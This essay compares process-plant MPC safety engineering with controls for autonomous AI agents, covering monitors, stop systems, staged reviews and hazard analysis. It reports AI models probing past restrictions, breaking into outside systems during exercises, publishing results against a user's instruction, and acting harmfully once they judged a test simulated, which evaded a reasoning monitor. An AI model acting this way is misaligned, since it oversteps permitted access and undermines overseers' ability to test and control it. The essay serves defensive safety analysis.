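An MPC controller with 20 MVs outputs only 20 numbers. An agent that can run commands on a server can do whatever its account allows, including things nobody thought to forbid. Engineers can limit the agent to a few fixed actions, such as restarting a server or going back to the previous version of a program, but then it can't make repairs that need anything else.

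Limiting the size of a move requires a scale, such as megawatts or milligrams. Some actions have no useful scale, since deleting a small file can be trivial or ruinous. Small moves also add up, which is why QDMC limited the running total of its planned moves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem in an experimental model that worked alone for long periods. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the session. The monitor's judgment of where a sequence is heading is much harder to verify than a sum. Where a scale exists, a simple total still works. For example, an agent allowed to change 10 customer records at a time could be limited to 100 a day.

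A controller with 20 MVs and 40 CVs has at most 800 responses, and engineers can describe each with three numbers, so a team can review them one by one. Nobody can review the predictions of an agent built on a large language model this way. Engineers can instead check each proposed action with a separate model, much as the chiller program filtered its candidates. Grid operators have simulators that calculate how much power each line would carry. Software teams can try a change on a test copy, though the copy never fully matches the real service. Doctors have no simulator that reliably predicts how one patient will respond to several drugs at once.

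MPC recalculates once a minute on units that often take hours to settle, so an operator usually has time to take over. Generator output on a power grid also changes gradually through the day, but a grid fault can spread within seconds, and only automatic relays are fast enough to respond. In software, an agent can issue several commands before a person has read the first. Incremental control, one of the design principles Dobbe takes from Leveson, gives the operator time and feedback between steps. A company could apply it to a software agent by delaying every deletion for an hour.

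The feedback can be misleading as well as late. Damage to a patient's kidneys may appear days after the dose that caused it. A server failure is obvious at once, but a company may not discover for months that someone has copied its data. An agent could therefore receive steady signs of success while causing harm, as the controller with the frozen analyzer did.

When someone switches MPC off, the PID loops hold their setpoints. An agent switched off mid-task may leave a database change half finished, which can be worse than either the old or the new version, and stopping some drug infusions abruptly can hurt the patient. Designers have to decide in advance what takes over at each point where an agent might be stopped, and staff need practice in working without it.

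Keeping protection out of the optimizer's reach is hardest in software operations, because the agent's job is to change software and most of the protection is software too. In a power grid, separate relays disconnect faulty lines, and a hospital could build dose limits into the infusion pump. Even a separate barrier may be weaker than its failure rate suggests, because LOPA assumes that safeguards fail at random, while an agent can keep trying different ways around them. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of finding a gap, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, while the long-running one often kept looking for a way past it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses "safety" for harm that a system may do to its surroundings and "security" for harm that the surroundings may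 do to it, so a barrier around such an agent has a security problem, because the agent is part of the barrier's surroundings.

### A trial with the output connected

Before an MPC controller goes live, it runs on real measurements with its outputs disconnected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes trials in which a similar disconnection failed. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security exercises that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended.

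A plant trial is safe whether or not the controller has information that it is a trial, because the controller is disconnected from the process. Engineers can confirm the disconnection by having the controller request a harmless setpoint change and checking that nothing moves. For an AI agent, they can try to reach an outside address from its environment before each run and check that the attempt fails.

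Some of the exercises also resembled an infeasible problem. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no intended solution within its scope. None of the instructions stated which systems were in scope. An MPC controller facing an infeasible problem normally misses its target rather than exceed the limits on its own moves. These models instead exceeded their limits in pursuit of the target. In one incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort the task. Agents could have a standard way to report that no permitted action will work, and tests could count how often they use it.

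Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. When the company tested its monitors on the same kinds of behavior, new monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. A monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A safety trip fails in the same way when it relies on the controller's own faulty sensor.

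### Reviews before each wider use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a process closer to staged commissioning. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 summarized it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's most advanced models go through three stages: research in isolated environments, use by the company's own staff, and release to outside users. A safety review covers both the model and its safeguards before each move to a wider stage. Models train without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

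OpenAI has also built a central stop system that, according to its *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the stop system goes down, output stops too, much as a trip valve closes when it loses power.

The 35 seconds a halt takes begin only after someone decides to stop the job. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after a person was involved (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Plants count an alarm as a safeguard only if a trained operator has a written response and enough time to carry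 it out, and the same rule would be useful for monitoring AI agents. A larger number of agents can also do more before a halt takes effect. OpenAI has used 10,000 of them on a single mathematical problem, and if each acted once every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions in those 35 seconds.

A plant leaves its trips unchanged when it widens an MPC controller's limits, whereas OpenAI changes which safeguards it relies on as a model gains access. During research it relies mainly on isolation. Once staff use a model in their daily work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. The company describes this as a large change in risk, and at that stage it relies more on the model's own behavior, filters and monitoring. Safety therefore depends more on the model's reliability as its authority grows, while plants normally give MPC no safety credit at any stage. OpenAI's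 reviews are also mainly internal, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board, while regulators and standards committees set much of what plants must do.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's long-term aim is full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. The company acknowledges that these will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

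### What safety researchers recommend

Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, calls for a shift from making components more reliable to enforcing limits on the behavior of the whole system. A safety argument would then have to show that those limits hold. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation, which are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews receive fresh measurements and know how to respond to changes. MPC is similar in that its predictions can be wrong, but it corrects them with fresh measurements.

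Reliable components can also cause an accident together. At Toledo, the level controllers helped cause one by passing a surge from vessel to vessel. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large international group of experts, includes methods for addressing this risk among the tools that AI developers could borrow from other industries. These methods require evidence that a system is safe both when it works as designed and when something breaks.

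Analysts can look for such hazards with Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), by examining how each control action could become dangerous. Dobbe's chapter lists four kinds of error: an unsafe action, a missing action, an action at the wrong time, and an action that lasts too long or stops too soon. For the grid agent, these might be overloading a line, failing to cut output when a line fails, cutting it too late, and keeping it cut after the line is back.

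Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that the companies building the most advanced AI do not describe in detail any structured approach to finding hazards. His trial of STPA found causes that a less structured analysis could miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same approach to ways people could lose control of AI, from systems that rapidly copy themselves elsewhere to a gradual loss of human influence. STPA can be used without a failure rate for the agent, which LOPA requires and nobody yet has.

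The plants' practice of having a controller advise operators before it took control transfers only in part, because an agent can act too often for a person to consider each step. Dobbe cites Kak and Green's warning that formal human oversight can become a rubber stamp and leave the frontline operator with the blame. Replaying old work may be more informative. OpenAI reruns records of its staff's coding sessions to measure a new model's tendencies, much as the Yokkaichi team compared its controller with past operation. With replays, an expert could study 200 complete cases carefully instead of approving 20,000 single steps.

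**Authority that grows with evidence.** Companies can gather evidence about agents faster than about distillation columns. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 1 task in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure, which takes a month at 1,000 tasks a day. But the tasks have to resemble the ones the agent will meet later. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of security exercises and found three of the incidents, which comprised six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. When the company rebuilt a similar situation, the worst model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer ones about 30 percent. A very low average failure rate can hide a situation in which failure is likely, just as a step test over a narrow range can hide a wrong gain. A new version of the model also makes the earlier count of tasks much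 less useful.

**Recording why people override.** Plants lost information when operators clamped a controller without leaving a reason. Users of OpenAI's monitor for long-running models face a similar decision, since they can continue the work if a warning seems false. If the company logged each reason and later checked a sample, it could tell whether the monitor warns too often or users have stopped reading the warnings. Dobbe writes that people often avoid reporting systems because the interface is awkward, nobody follows up, or they fear someone will use the report against them. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication.

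**Separate protection.** The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy advises organizations to build a wider system around a generative AI tool to compensate for its failures. It warns that the effort may be closer to building custom software than to using a purchased program, and that a use that worked in a prototype may prove unviable. Budgets often leave out this work because the tool itself is quick to try. A refinery could not leave out its trips (automatic shutdowns), because it needs them whether or not it installs model predictive control (MPC).

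**Named owners after launch.** Many MPC applications lost value after the project team moved on. Dobbe describes a more dangerous decline, documented by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in which systems tend to drift towards higher risk under pressure to cut costs. Dobbe wants organizations to assign responsibility for watching for this drift. With AI agents that responsibility is easy to lose, because one company trains the model, another sets its permissions and someone else gives it the task. In a 2025 paper, Dobbe argues that developers and deployers, who can foresee malfunctions, should not leave lay users to catch them. A hospital would need to know when its supplier changes the model, and someone on its own staff would need the authority to go back to working without it.

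*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of lessons from past disasters, identifies causes of disasters that no technical design removes, including a permanent culture of rushing, misaligned incentives, compliance for show and standards that are easy to game. The service factor is a mild example of an easily gamed standard, because clamping can inflate it. A measure such as the share of tasks an AI agent finishes without human help would have the same problem.

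### Why the comparison may mislead

An MPC controller's only goal is a formula with limits. People usually give an agent its goal in a sentence, such as "keep the service running," which doesn't specify what the agent may sacrifice to do so. Engineers normally build protection from a specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes functional safety assessment, the practice behind plant trips, as a systematic evaluation of possible failures that includes hazard analysis, specification, design and verification. Nobody can write a complete specification for a general assistant. An agent can cause harm even without open-ended goals. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, and the damage came from pursuing a narrow goal by means that nobody had listed.

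This makes the second difference, the range of possible actions, more important than the first. MPC cannot open a valve that is missing from its list of MVs, even if that would raise profit. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user told a model to post results only inside the company, but the model got past its restrictions and published them outside because the task's instructions called for publication. Fixed tools and separate permissions can limit an AI to a similar list of allowed actions. The analogy then depends on whether those barriers hold against a system that looks for gaps, and the plants have no experience with such systems.

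MPC also behaves the same way in a trial as in service if its inputs are the same. An agent's inputs may include clues that it is in a test. Anthropic repeated its most serious scenario in a simulation with two newer models, and both took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were correct, the result doesn't show what they would do on a real system, and Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from it. Plant engineers could make a simulation more realistic by adding errors to the simulated plant, but there is no equally simple correction for a system that may act differently when it detects a test.

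*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers who look to nuclear regulation for rules on domestic AI safety are fairly optimistic about adapting them. These writers also recognize difficulties particular to AI: the models are opaque, technology companies control them, their safety goals can be ambiguous, and much of the relevant information is sensitive. The ambiguous goals matter most for the comparison with refineries. Everyone in a plant agrees that a burst column is an accident, so the hazard team knows what its trips have to prevent.

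MPC's record also comes mainly from steady operation, with operators taking over in upsets, while hospitals and grid operators may want help most in emergencies. That record gives little reason to expect autonomous AI to succeed or fail in those conditions. The closest test in the process industries is the work on abnormal situations that Honeywell and others have begun. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) takes up the same problem for chemical plants.

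Dobbe goes further in the 2025 paper and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. The argument relies on Leveson's "curse of flexibility", the idea that because software has no physical limits, people keep adding functions until nobody fully understands it. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe recommends simpler models that engineers can analyze together with the rest of the system. The Yokkaichi controller is narrow in this sense, with two valves and one level to hold. A hospital could follow the advice by using one program to adjust a single drug within fixed limits, but it would give up an agent that could also read the notes, order the tests and notice that the patient was taking something else.
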